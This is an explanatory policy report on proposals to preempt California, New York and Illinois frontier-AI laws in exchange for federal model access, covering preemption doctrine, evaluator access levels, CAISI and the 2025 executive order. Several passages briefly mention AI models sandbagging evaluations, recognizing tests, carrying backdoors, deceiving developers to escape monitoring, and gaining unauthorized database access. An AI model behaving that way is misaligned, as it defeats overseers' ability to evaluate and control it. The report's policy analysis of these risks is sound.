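# Federal preemption of state AI laws in exchange for government access to frontier models: the arguments and trade-offs

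## How preemption of state law and government access to AI models work

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Since 2025, AI companies, the White House and members of Congress have proposed preempting state AI rules. Under many of these proposals, developers would be exempt from some or all of the state rules, and in return the federal government could examine their most capable models before release, require audits, or stop a release.

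Frontier models are the most capable models of their day, and several laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. In March 2025, OpenAI offered the simplest version of the trade, federal access to models in exchange for preemption of state laws. Most later packages pair preemption with something other than access. By early December 2026, the federal government was getting access to frontier models while the state laws remained in place.

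Preemption and government access can each be narrow or broad. A preemption clause can override a single disclosure rule or bar nearly anything a state might do about AI. Access can mean an ordinary user account, or the trained model itself along with the company's internal files.

### Preemption

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them even when state law conflicts. Preemption is common, and federal statutes displace some state law on drugs, banking, air travel, securities, car safety and tobacco. In *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) sort the Supreme Court's cases by how Congress expresses its intent to preempt state law.

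In express preemption, Congress writes a clause into a statute to override state law. The federal car-safety statute, for example, bars states from enforcing vehicle safety standards that differ from the federal ones.

Courts can find field preemption even when a statute has no preemption clause. They do so when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that they conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate it. The registration of foreign nationals is such a field. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to break the federal rule on carrying registration papers, although the provision only repeated what federal law already required.

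Conflict preemption applies when a particular state law conflicts with federal law. The Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on those with less than 8%, which would make it illegal to sell any avocado in that state. A state law is also preempted if it is an obstacle to what Congress set out to do. The Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies' purchases from companies doing business with Burma, because Congress had given the president flexibility over Burma sanctions and the state's extra penalties reduced that flexibility.

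Lawyers can dispute the boundaries of these categories. The Court calls impossibility a "demanding defense", so a developer that can satisfy both a federal and a state AI disclosure law by filing two reports probably could not use it. But the Court has interpreted "impossible" somewhat loosely. Federal law requires makers of generic drugs to copy the brand-name label. When patients sued under state law over missing warnings, the Court threw out the suits, even though the makers could have asked the federal drug regulator for a new label or stopped selling the drug.

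States keep some authority even in fields that federal law occupies. The federal government regulates nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reasons were economic. The Court also let stand a punitive damages award against a nuclear laboratory over an employee's plutonium contamination. By analogy, a federal statute on frontier AI safety would not automatically bar every state lawsuit over an AI accident.

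Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state laws on health, safety and welfare, which states have traditionally regulated. Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, and that since a 2016 decision the lower courts have disagreed over whether it still applies to express preemption clauses. Congress can protect state law more directly with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that remain in force.

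Even a savings clause may not protect a state-law claim from preemption. The federal car-safety statute has one, under which meeting the federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability at common law (the judge-made law behind most injury suits). In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a suit over a car with no driver's airbag, the Supreme Court relied on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt the claim. But it held that the claim was preempted by implication, because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among several kinds of restraint. The Court later allowed a suit over rear seatbelts to proceed because giving carmakers a choice was not an important federal aim in that case.

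*Geier* depended on the distinction between a federal floor and a federal ceiling, which recurs throughout the AI debate. A floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, as the federal hazardous-waste statute expressly allows, while a ceiling forbids stricter state rules. The Court treated the airbag regulation as both a floor and a ceiling.

Congress can also set a ceiling on state regulation while regulating very little itself. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", and Congress cut back its own regulation of them at the same time. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, points out in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the law left many state rules in place, including those on lost luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots.

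All of this requires a law passed by Congress. A president cannot get the same result with an executive order, which only instructs the executive branch. The order on state AI laws that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directs officials to sue states, look for ways to withhold grants from them, and draft a bill for Congress (Federal Register, 2025). Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that the order displaced no state law, could not have done so, and did not claim to. Some headlines nonetheless treated it as preemption.

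The president's one indirect route to preemption is through federal agencies, which can issue regulations that override state law if Congress has given them authority over the subject. Trump's AI order asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But the president cannot give agencies authority that Congress has not, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) notes that Congress has not delegated to him the power to preempt state AI rules.

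### Model access

Model access is what a developer lets an outside evaluator use or see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how deep the evaluator's access to the model goes, how much the company discloses about the model, and how long the evaluator has.

Suppose the evaluator has an ordinary customer's access and wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model refuses the evaluator's requests, that shows the safeguards held against those particular prompts, but very little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

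To test what a model is able to do, the evaluator asks the developer to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or to supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. This is still black-box access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. If the developer also shows the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, the evaluator can better distinguish a refusal or a suspiciously weak performance from real inability.

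When a test at this level finds no problems, the reliability of that result depends on the prompts used. Testers can't try every input, so they can easily miss rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who draws 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

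Grey-box access gives an evaluator a partial view of the model's internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next fragment of text, and use them to estimate the chance of a dangerous answer without waiting for one to appear. Or the evaluator might fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen data, to see what someone determined to misuse it could make it do. Fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on the model's capabilities.

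White-box access means full access to a model's internals, including the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), the activations (the values computed inside it as it runs), and the gradients (which show how changing the weights would change its behavior). Evaluators can use this access to look for things that questioning the model never brings out. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which tampering with a model's internals exposed dangerous capabilities that ordinary testing had missed. The weights can stay with the developer, which can offer many of the same tools through a controlled interface or have the evaluators work on site.

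Outsiders need a company's records to check whether its own tests agree with what it published, what it trained the model on, and which incidents it has logged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to training data, source code, logs and internal documents "outside-the-box" access. Companies may disclose very little of this information. For example, OpenAI once assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Full test reports and transcripts would let an outsider check whether a model scored well because it was safe, because the testing was poor, or because it recognized the test.

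Researchers define the levels of model access differently. Charnock and colleagues class access to a helpful-only model as black-box and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classes both as "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating accidents, uses "grey-box" for access to server logs and system prompts but not the weights. A bill that promised the government "grey-box access" without defining the term would do little to specify what access the government would get.

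The length of evaluators' access matters as much as its depth. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

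Developers have reasons to limit access to their models. Log-probabilities alone can let an outsider work out details of a model's architecture, and a helpful-only model would be dangerous if leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, and they would match access to the stakes. Queries and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access and comprehensive information would be appropriate when the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result. This is a judgment, not a measured finding, but it bears directly on any proposal to let a government block a model. At present, developers mostly decide how much access to give. Third parties often get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

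### CAISI

The federal office that makes most of the requests for access to frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023 (EA Crux Project, *US AI Safety Institute*, wiki entry). The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In September 2026 the president began a campaign to rename AI itself "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026), and the office became CAISSI to match. This report calls it CAISI because that was its name during most of the events that follow.

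The US center for AI safety gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The head of NIST is also its acting director, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI has no general power to compel anyone. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as making "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to write it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). *The strongest AI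 bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later proposals that would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Five questions to ask of each deal

The offers, bills and bargains since 2025 combine these elements in different ways. Five questions bring out what each side would give and get.

1. **Which state laws fall?** A clause can name its targets or sweep. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, proposed in 2025 to preempt four categories of state law, on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Even then the definitions matter: Bullock thought the mental-health category far too wide.

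2. **For how long?** Preemption lasts until Congress repeals it, unless the statute contains a sunset, a date on which the provision expires. Ball suggested three years. Bullock thought that even this might be too long, given that three years before he wrote, ChatGPT had not yet come out.

3. **What does the federal government get?** If the answer is access, it matters which version of the model evaluators see, what records come with it, and how many days they have before release. Often the answer is something else, such as audits or incident reports.

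4. **Can the government enforce it?** A statutory duty with a penalty behind it is worth more to the government than a promise to cooperate.

5. **Who can withdraw?** A company can stop volunteering. A president can revoke a predecessor's order, as Trump did with Biden's on AI in January 2025. To undo a preemption statute before any sunset, the states would need another act of Congress.

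## The state laws at stake: California, New York and Illinois

A federal law preempting state rules on frontier AI would mainly displace three statutes: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Legislators wrote these laws to regulate developers of the most capable models and address the disasters such models might cause. States have enacted about 150 AI laws in total, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), and a broadly worded clause could preempt many of the others too.

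Under the three laws, states get published safety frameworks, reports on new models, notices of serious incidents and, in Illinois, audits. None of the laws gives a state the right to test a model or to block its release because it is dangerous. Preemption would therefore take away the disclosure duties and the state attorneys general's power to enforce them, but the states would lose no access to models, since they have none.

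### Who is covered, and for which risks

The three laws share most of their definitions. They apply the 10^26-operation threshold to general-purpose models, and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it along with the original training run. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

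In California, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would therefore have to publish a short report with the model and notify the state of serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The state could not fine it for ignoring either duty, because the law's penalty clause applies only to large developers. The penalty clause in Illinois has the same limit.

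These laws also define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased hiring decisions, lost jobs and a chatbot's harm to a single child.

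### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its central requirement is that large developers write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and follow it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover the risks of using the company's models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

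The company decides what the framework contains, and SB 53 does not define how much risk is too much or which safeguards are enough. But once the framework is public, a large developer that breaks it violates state law. A large developer also violates the law if it makes a materially false statement about following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national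 security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the summaries or incident reports through a records request, but the state may share the incident reports with the federal government.

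SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court may award attorney's fees.

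Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Earlier drafts of California's bill were stricter. Before it passed, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In July 2025 they also added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, then later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

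### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Legislators rewrote it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). It still differs from SB 53 in giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and in setting penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also keep a filing with the state on their ownership and business, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, a power that no California agency has over safety frameworks. However, CSIS found no whistleblower protections in the act.

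Illinois has gone furthest. Its bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's SB 53 nearly word for word. The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

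The company hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may, however, require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report states whether the company has substantially complied with the framework and transparency duties, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

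This gives an outsider more to examine than the other two laws do, but the audit checks compliance, so a company could pass by faithfully following a framework that tolerated large risks. Access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for checking compliance also may not include access to a model without its safeguards, so the auditor might be unable to run the kinds of test described in the previous section.

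Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The filers share the cost of running the program, and a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The requirement does not allow the agency to reject a company because its model is unsafe, even though it looks a little like a license.

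| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amended 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
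| Report with each new model | All frontier developers; more from large ones | Similar | Similar; risk summaries must be machine-readable |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Ownership filing | No | Yes | Yes |
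| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### How a federal rule can stand in for a state one

SB 53 lets California accept a federal substitute for its incident-reporting rules without preemption by Congress. The state's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as the substitute. The federal standard must be aimed at catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, but it does not have to require reports to the state.

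A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the office. From then on, it satisfies the state's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it violates SB 53, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it is a large developer. This arrangement could give legal force to a federal guidance document that no federal agency can enforce. The developer can later return to the state rules, and the office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

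With this concession, the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough, keeps its enforcement power, and can withdraw it later. Under preemption, Congress would make that decision and the state would be bound by it. The concession is also small, since it covers only incident reporting and leaves the safety framework, the transparency reports and the whistleblower rules in place.

Illinois has a broader version with stricter conditions. Its emergency management agency "shall" designate a qualifying federal standard, and a developer that meets the standard can count as complying with the whole act. To qualify, the standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois law and require independent audits at least about as strict.

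Federal model access would not count as a substitute under either clause. Even if CAISI spent months testing a model, the developer would still have to submit incident reports to California, because pre-deployment testing is not incident reporting. In Illinois, it would also need an audit. Congress has passed no incident-reporting law for frontier models, so neither state currently has a federal statute to designate.

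Another Illinois bill would have rewarded cooperation with Washington more generously. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced that February, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met the publication condition by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This safe harbor, a legal protection for companies that meet a stated condition, resembles the federal trade of access for relief, except that the state would have offered the relief. Cunningham later co-sponsored the act that Illinois adopted, which contains no such shield.

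### The case for state oversight

The most obvious argument for keeping the three state laws is that if Congress preempted them and put nothing in their place, developers would have no general statutory duty to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident. Defenders of the laws see them as a backstop because a state attorney general could still sue if a company stopped cooperating with CAISI or a new administration lost interest.

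The state duties may also help the federal government. California can forward incident reports to federal officials, and whistleblowers there can report directly to a federal authority. A preemption law that removed those provisions without replacing them would leave federal officials knowing less about the companies they were trying to oversee.

These three laws are similar, which weakens the best objection to state laws in general, that companies have to follow many different ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills had moved away from liability and toward transparency after the fight over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York then rewrote its law to resemble California's, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring both. The deadlines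 still differ, but a company can meet all of them by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 when lives are at risk.

The states may also have converged because they settled for what companies would accept. CSIS found that the heaviest proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down, and no later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has included that requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an early version of the RAISE Act required outside audits, but legislators removed them after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Illinois revived the audit requirement despite fierce lobbying from tech companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. If Congress had preempted state law in 2025, no state could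 have tried requiring audits.

The argument for letting states experiment is that early laws can produce evidence for later ones. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve coauthors (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 is supposed to ease this by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and it has to follow federal definitions where they suit the law's purposes. One of the report's coauthors has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, so not all of them are outsiders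 to the system they assess. *Trust but Verify* argues that California will still need better evaluators, fuller incident reporting, and an answer to AI that automates its own development.

Some support also comes from the right. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, compares the three laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

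Some supporters of the state laws do not want them to last. *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, calls them temporary and accepts that a similar federal law could preempt them, as long as states keep their authority over matters such as electricity rates and water use. Others, including Bullock, think serious regulation of frontier AI will need the federal government's capacity. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also argues that states have found it much easier than Congress to pass laws, and that they meant these three as a foundation for later ones. On that view, preemption would also block the laws states would have passed next, and Congress might take years to fill the gap.

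California and Illinois see some value in uniform rules and don't let every level of government experiment with its own. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois bars its local governments from regulating frontier models. The two states disagree with supporters of federal preemption about which level of government should have the final say, and about whether anyone should give up a working law before its replacement exists.

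### Compliance so far

The laws have little track record, mostly because they are new. Only California's was in effect by early December 2026. New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect in January 2027, and Illinois doesn't require any company to undergo an audit until 2028. A three-year freeze enacted by Congress in 2027 would stop the audits before the first one took place.

Even in California, outsiders can read only companies' published frameworks and transparency reports, not their internal-use summaries or incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing annual incident summaries until January 1, 2027, when the attorney general's summaries of whistleblower reports also start. Both will be anonymized and aggregated. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far. Companies may be complying, the attorney general may not have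 been looking hard, or the law may be difficult to break, and the public evidence does not show which.

The state may also receive few incident reports. Ziosi and coauthors report that models have recently found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. SB 53 may not require such events to be reported, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

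If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably have no duty to report the theft under SB 53. A model that broke into a database without injuring anyone would also usually fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, unless it had deceived its developer in the way the definition describes. A low incident count in California's first summary could therefore reflect the definition as much as the models' behavior. Illinois copied the definition, so its law has the same gap despite its shorter reporting deadline.

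The clearest evidence on the safety frameworks concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework Bullock calls "barebones", with only cursory and general descriptions of how the company reduces risk. Bullock thinks it still complies with SB 53, because the statute requires companies to address certain subjects but specifies very little about how well they must do so. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors usually do.

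This is a weakness because the companies that already published detailed frameworks were not the ones that most needed a law. The legislature itself found that the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that some were not reporting consistently or fully enough. SB 53 may even give companies a reason to be vague, because a company that promises a specific test before every release breaks the law if it skips the test, while the attorney general has much less to enforce if the company promises only to take appropriate steps.

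Ziosi and coauthors list how detailed a framework must be among the choices California still faces as it implements the law. That choice would not be easy to enforce, because the statute gives no agency express power to set minimum contents. The attorney general could sue, arguing that a few general sentences do not "describe" a company's approach, but the outcome would be uncertain and the penalty at stake would be $1 million.

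New York is better equipped in principle, because its Department of Financial Services could write rules that require more detail. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could press California software companies as hard as the federal Commerce Department could, for both practical and constitutional reasons. The Illinois audits will help only if the auditors are demanding. The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but it gives no agency explicit authority to define these requirements. Since each company picks and pays its own auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The ban on paying for a particular result does not prevent this, because a company can hire a different auditor the following year.

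## The 2025 moratorium and the December 2025 executive order

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried twice to stop states from regulating AI, with little or no federal regulation to replace state laws. Both attempts failed, and President Trump then signed an executive order that relied on suing states and threatening to withhold their grants. None of these measures required developers to give the federal government access to their models, or anything else, in exchange for relief from state laws.

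### The moratorium

The House passed its version of the moratorium in May 2025 as part of that year's budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the exceptions: laws that mainly make it easier to adopt AI, general laws that treat AI like any other technology, and provisions that impose criminal liability.

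The clause covered much more than chatbots and frontier models. It defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. A landlord's tenant-screening score could qualify. Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void an Illinois ban on discriminatory use of AI in hiring, and might void part of a Texas privacy law that lets people opt out of automated profiling.

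A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the chamber's rules exclude provisions that have no real effect on federal spending or revenue. To meet this requirement, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service. States that wanted BEAD money would have had to pause their AI regulation. The Senate text also dropped the exception for criminal liability.

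Senators disagreed about how much money a state would lose by refusing the moratorium. The bill added only $500 million to a $42.45 billion program. But Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it also let the Commerce Department cancel its existing commitments to the states and reissue them with the moratorium as a condition. Cruz said the conditions were narrower. If Cantwell was right, states would have had to give up AI regulation for ten years to keep money the federal government had already promised them.

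On July 1, 2025, after a last-minute compromise on a five-year version failed, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin somewhat exaggerates the opposition. Cruz also voted to remove it, since by then it had no chance of passing.

The second attempt came that November, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise suggested putting a ban on state AI laws in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump called for "one Federal Standard". *Trump revives unpopular Ted Cruz plan to punish states* reports that Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said states had to take the lead because Congress had not yet produced suitable legislation. Congress left the ban out despite intense pressure from Trump, the White House and the tech industry, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*.

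### The executive order

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. The text in the Federal Register gives these instructions:

| Part | What it directs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | The attorney general forms a group whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| List of state laws | The Commerce Department publishes an evaluation that names "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days (March 11, 2026) |
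| Broadband money | Commerce makes states with listed laws ineligible for some leftover BEAD funds, as far as federal law allows | 90 days |
| Other grants | Agencies consider requiring states not to pass such laws, or not to enforce them while a grant lasts | None |
| Disclosure standard | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
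| Deception policy | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | 90 days |
| Legislation | White House advisers recommend a preemption law to Congress | None |

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI from its legislative recommendation for preemption, but it does not stop the task force from challenging those laws, including ones on child safety.

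Much of the rest depends on the Commerce list. Until it exists, no state is formally ineligible for broadband money and the FCC's 90 days do not begin. The department missed the March deadline and still had not published the list in late June, according to Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom in a Washington Legal Foundation (2026) commentary.

The broadband conditions were late too. About $21 billion of the program's money remains, and states want to know whether they can spend it on things other than building networks. In March, Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency responsible, had postponed guidance on this and on which states might be ineligible. In June the agency's head promised guidance "this summer". Roll Call's *NTIA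 opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that on September 3 the agency offered some of the money for homes that earlier rounds had missed and left other uses for later. At the end of that month, Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that senators of both parties were still asking for the guidance.

Because the list is delayed, any state considering an AI bill has to guess whether its money is at risk. A published list would have told most states that their money was safe and given the listed states something to challenge in court.

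### The order in court

The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9, 2026, within the deadline. Its first case concerned Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state AI law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law would have made AI companies take steps to prevent their products from disadvantaging people by race, sex or other protected traits in decisions about things such as jobs and loans. xAI sued on April 9, and the department moved to join the suit two weeks later.

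Colorado's attorney general agreed almost immediately to pause enforcement. Jung counts this as the task force's first win and writes that the court then "fully blocked enforcement". A summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describes only an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction. No court appears to have decided whether the law was constitutional.

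The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one, weeks before the original would have taken effect on June 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The replacement takes effect in January 2027. The suit probably contributed to the change, but legislators had already postponed the original act once because they were unhappy with it.

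The Colorado case offers little help in challenging the state frontier laws. The Justice Department argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause by making companies guard against unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. California's SB 53 has no comparable provision. The order also suggests that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws, but hardly any of them cover frontier models. Jung adds that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department relied on a private plaintiff in Colorado and would have a harder time suing alone.

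The department's next known intervention had even less to do with frontier safety. In August 2026 it filed a brief supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Both chambers of the state legislature had passed the ban almost unanimously. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department cited the December order in its brief, objected that the ban could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, and warned states against measures that harm national security. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, according to Fortune (2026).

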